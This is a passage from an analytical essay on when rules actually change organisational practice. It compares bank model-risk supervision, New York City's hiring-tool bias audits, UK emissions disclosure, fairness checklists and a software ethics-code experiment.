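It is harder to show that supervision was the cause. A bank with a bad credit model loses money, so it has its own reason to check the model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises other banks, did not adopt the guidance until 2017. Researchers could try to separate the two motives by comparing model failures at those banks before then with failures at banks already covered, though the two groups may differ in other ways, such as size. A well-kept inventory also doesn't show that the models became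 more accurate or that borrowers got fairer decisions.

### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge but is less demanding.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
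| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is common practice |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than where they sit in the organisation |
| Harm that counts | Includes financial loss, poor decisions and damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks covered | Banks of any size, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
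| Generative AI and agents | No mention | Outside its scope |

Supervisors will not criticize banks just for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

The lighter approach is reasonable in some respects, since a small bank with three simple models may gain little from an annual validation, and a separate validation department can still do poor work. But validators may have had influence partly because everyone knew an examiner would read their findings. If an executive wants to launch a profitable model quickly, a validator can now point only to good practice.

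The narrower definition of harm matters more to customers. A bank that refuses a creditworthy applicant loses a little interest, while the applicant may lose a house. Discrimination law still applies to lending, but the guidance gives banks no separate reason to count the applicant's loss. Banks also have less reason to worry about bad publicity, because the Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that it would no longer consider reputational risk in its examinations.

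### Why generative AI fits badly

Almost every part of the older method is harder to apply to generative AI. Under SR 11-7, a model produced quantitative estimates, but a chatbot produces text. A validator can compare a predicted default with the actual outcome, but there may be no single correct reply to a customer's complaint. A bank usually can't inspect the design of a model it rents, and the supplier may change that model before the next annual review. The same system may draft emails in one department and summarise loan files in another, so testing it for one purpose reveals little about how well it serves the other.

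The agencies excluded generative AI and agents from the April guidance because these technologies were "novel and rapidly evolving". Their reasoning is understandable, but it left banks to decide for themselves how to control the least familiar models. The agencies planned to ask banks and others for information on the subject.

In November, the OCC's framework for examiners filled part of the gap. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the damage it could do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action beforehand, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in.

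Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that change often or give varying answers. It also notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. The framework's examples of business activities don't include hiring, so a bank's CV tool could easily get less attention than its lending model.

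Supervisors are asking more questions even as their written guidance becomes less demanding. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the group representing these agencies has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

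A bank that expects those questions has a reason to prepare answers, regardless of what the guidance requires. But examiners must also be able to act on a bad answer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks.

### New York City's bias audits

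New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" without an audit from the past year (Mayuga, 2025). They must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups.

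In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked employers' compliance about five months after the law took effect. They had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, so these figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, that means using the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it override another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could buy the same CV tool and have different duties because one describes the ranking as decisive and the other calls it one consideration among many. Each employer makes this judgment itself, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge it.

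An employer that publishes nothing might therefore use no such tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also be waiting for an auditor, not know about the law, or have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer has complied. If the law covered tools at only 40 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean that 45% of those employers had published one. If it covered tools at 300, the figure would be 6%.

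The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, the US rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination in hiring, but employers with bad results have good reason not to publish. For example, 50 employers might have tools with ratios above 0.8 and another 50 might have tools with ratios below it. If 15 employers from the first group published their audits but only one from the second did, about 94% of the published audits would show ratios above 0.8, even though only half the tools had them.

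Publishing an audit can be riskier for an employer than not publishing one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. The city also sets no pass mark, so an employer with a poor result can comply by publishing it and keep using the tool.

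*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors also have wide discretion over how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can leave out data from certain periods as long as they disclose this. The law also places duties on employers but not on vendors, although vendors usually hold the training data and control the model.

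### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The city relied on job seekers to report violations. To do so, an applicant would have to find the notice, understand it, suspect that something was wrong and know whom to tell. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in its summary, *New Research*, that applicants can't be expected to find or use these disclosures.

Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the agency when they published their study. A later review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, suggests that complaints may not have been getting through. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that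 employers were following the law.

In a review covering July 2023 to June 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

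The agency may now have more capacity to keep those promises. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, more money and staff, and generally more aggressive enforcement. Inspectors could ask an employer how its recruiters use a ranking, then decide for themselves whether the law applies. That would do more to resolve null compliance than searching company websites again.

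The law created a market for auditors and made a few audit results public. No one knows whether it has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that researchers can't find out as long as employers decide whether the law covers them.

### Procedures that courts accept as proof

Edelman, whose research on discrimination law produced the theory of symbolic compliance, traced the problem to vague duties. US employment law banned discrimination without specifying what an employer had to do to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with policies, training and complaint procedures. These spread from company to company until judges also began to see them as signs of fair treatment, which meant that companies had in effect helped decide what counted as compliance.

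Edelman and colleagues tested the last step by analysing 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 (*When Organizations Rule*, 2011). Over time, judges became more likely to infer fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without examining whether it worked. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power.

Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy law. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) argues that companies have handed much of the work of compliance to in-house professionals and outside vendors, who tend to interpret the law in terms of the company's needs. An impact assessment can then become a form that protects the company when someone complains, while the product keeps collecting the same data.

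But vague law can also strengthen the people who do this work. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers at US companies for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). Many attributed their influence partly to the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator with broad powers that could be hard to predict. Executives who didn't know exactly what the regulator would punish had a reason to listen to someone who followed it closely. As leaders in their field, the interviewees probably had more influence than most privacy officers. Still, their accounts suggest that vagueness does the most damage when the forum is passive, as it was in New York, or accepts paperwork too readily.

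Some procedures also work better than others. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared their diversity programmes with federal data on who became a manager. Diversity training and evaluations of managers were the least effective. Measures that made particular people responsible for progress, such as committees and dedicated staff, led to the broadest increases in the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Training worked better in companies that had such measures.

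Those companies chose their own programmes, so the more committed ones may have done better anyway. But the study measured a result that mattered outside the personnel department, which research on AI governance seldom does. It also somewhat supports the advice to name a risk owner for each AI system.

### Law as a source of staff and money

Law seems to affect which AI risks practitioners notice. Deng and colleagues found four papers that compared practitioners' concerns, and privacy ranked first in all of them. Practitioners in Europe were also consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often credited EU rules such as the GDPR. These comparisons can't separate law from culture, since Europeans may have passed strict privacy laws because they already cared about privacy. In Australia, practitioners cited the government's voluntary principles, so official guidance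 can raise awareness even without penalties.

A law can also require companies to provide staff and resources. Under the GDPR, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, give that person the resources to do the job and let them report to the highest level of management. The organisations may not dismiss the officer for doing the job. Such requirements would help the volunteers described in early studies of responsible AI, who had no budget or protection.

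Companies may start preparing before a law applies. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews with 34 people who worked in or around AI ethics auditing, and describes a field that grew quickly in anticipation of regulation. Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use expected regulation as a signal to encourage companies to build their capacity for this work. A manager who wants to hire two engineers for bias testing can make a stronger case by citing a deadline and a possible fine than by citing a statement of values.

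Preparing for expected regulation has limits, however. Schiff and colleagues found that audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, where regulators had focused, and often lacked both measures of success and reporting to outsiders. Companies also prepare only while they believe the deadline will hold, and the EU may have weakened that belief by postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems. Even where laws were already in force, studies of finance, healthcare and personnel departments found that fairness tests were formally required but there was no staff to run them.

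### What happened when companies had to report emissions

The clearest evidence that disclosure rules can change behaviour comes from climate policy. In 2013, the UK began requiring listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but did not require them to emit less. Downar and colleagues (2021) found that these companies then cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Saeri and colleagues cite this study as a precedent for AI.

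The comparison with other European companies helps rule out changes that affected everyone, such as a recession. For example, if British companies' emissions fell from 100 to 88 while their European peers' fell from 100 to 96, the British figure would be about 8% lower than expected (88 divided by 96 is 0.92). This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers could also measure emissions with data that plants had to submit under the EU's carbon trading scheme, so they didn't have to rely on what companies chose to disclose in their annual reports.

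Local Law 144 also requires disclosure without setting a limit, but its effects are much harder to see. One difference is that a company knows whether it is listed in the UK, while an employer can dispute whether the law covers its tool. Emissions also have a common unit, so an investor can compare this year's tonnes with last year's or a competitor's more easily than two paragraphs about algorithmic bias.

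Saeri and colleagues think AI risk reporting is at the start of the path that climate reporting took, from inconsistent voluntary statements to a common framework and then a legal duty. Britain required emissions reporting four years before the framework they describe, so governments may not need a common framework before they make AI risk reporting mandatory. But companies already had accepted methods for counting emissions, so a similar AI rule would work best for things they can count, such as serious incidents or the share of high-risk systems with a recent independent test.

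### Checklists, templates and codes

Companies can also try to change daily work even when no law requires it. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist designed with 48 practitioners. The checklist covers a product from the first idea through to after launch, so a team can consider who might lose out before it builds anything. Practitioners thought a checklist could turn informal efforts into a regular process and give employees who already worried about fairness a legitimate reason to raise it. They also feared that teams would tick the boxes without thinking seriously about fairness.

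A general checklist still needs adapting to each product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio and colleagues studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations might adapt a fairness checklist. Adapting it helped people develop a common vocabulary for fairness, but it also created extra work and disagreements about who should do it. The CV vendor would have to give someone time to turn "consider affected groups" into a question about parents returning to work.

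Bogucka and colleagues worked with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts to develop a template for AI impact assessment reports, drawing on the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 (*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, 2024). They then used it to write a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Eight of the company's practitioners and five compliance experts evaluated the report and found that the template captured the necessary information. Participants could imagine using the template during design as well as before launch.

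These studies suggest that people are more likely to accept a tool they helped shape, but they don't show that the tool makes products safer or fairer. Participants who have spent hours improving a checklist with friendly researchers may also judge it generously, and may not use it just before a launch.

Evidence from surgery suggests that adopting a safety procedure may not be enough to improve outcomes. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. But in 2014 Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used checklists. The Ontario hospitals had lower death rates to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Some surgical teams may also have filled in the form without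 having the conversation it was meant to prompt.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) tested a code of ethics more directly. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 hypothetical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body, and found no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

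The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the 168 participants split evenly between two groups and half of each group chose the more ethical answer to a dilemma, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points. The experiment also tested a brief reminder, not years of training or a code that an employer enforces. But many companies do little more than publish their principles and ask staff to read them, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that to change decisions much.

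### Conditions that recur

The cases differ too much for a simple ranking, but a comparison shows what the more successful ones had in common.

| Case | Is it clear who is covered? | What can others check? | Who checks? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models under SR 11-7 | Yes | Predictions against outcomes | Validators and examiners | Inventories became common; effect on borrowers unknown |
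| Local Law 144 | No | Selection rates, if published | The city, rarely until recently | Few published audits; effect on bias unknown |
| UK emissions reporting | Yes | Tonnes of emissions | Investors and the public | Emissions about 8% lower than expected |
| Fairness checklist | The team decides | Whatever the team records | Mostly colleagues | Shared vocabulary; effect on products unknown |
| Code of ethics | Yes, in the experiment | Nothing specific | Nobody | No detectable effect |

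Companies seem to put rules into practice when they can't easily claim an exemption, when others can check something definite, and when someone is likely to check it. The studies of privacy officers and diversity programmes indicate that companies also need people with the time and authority to do the work. The assurance reviews in EY's survey reportedly changed deployment decisions, which is consistent with this. An agreed measure isn't enough on its own. Auditors under New York's law all calculate similar ratios, but employers can avoid publishing them.

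The causal evidence is weaker than the pattern might suggest. Only the study of the code and the study of emissions compared people or companies subject to a rule with a suitable group that wasn't, and neither examined a company's AI systems. The banking evidence comes largely from supervisors' and banks' own descriptions of normal practice. There are also too few cases to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. For example, banks had clear measures, independent validators and frequent examinations at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

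Researchers with access to supervisory records could check whether banks still validate their older models as often after the changes of April 2026, now that nobody will criticise them for ignoring the guidance. They could also compare banks just above the $30 billion threshold with those just below it, and check whether errors in credit models last longer where validation becomes less frequent. If the routines survive and errors stay rare, banks probably came to value the checks for their own sake, whereas less validation and longer-lasting errors would mean that pressure from examiners probably mattered more than the banks' own interest in good models.
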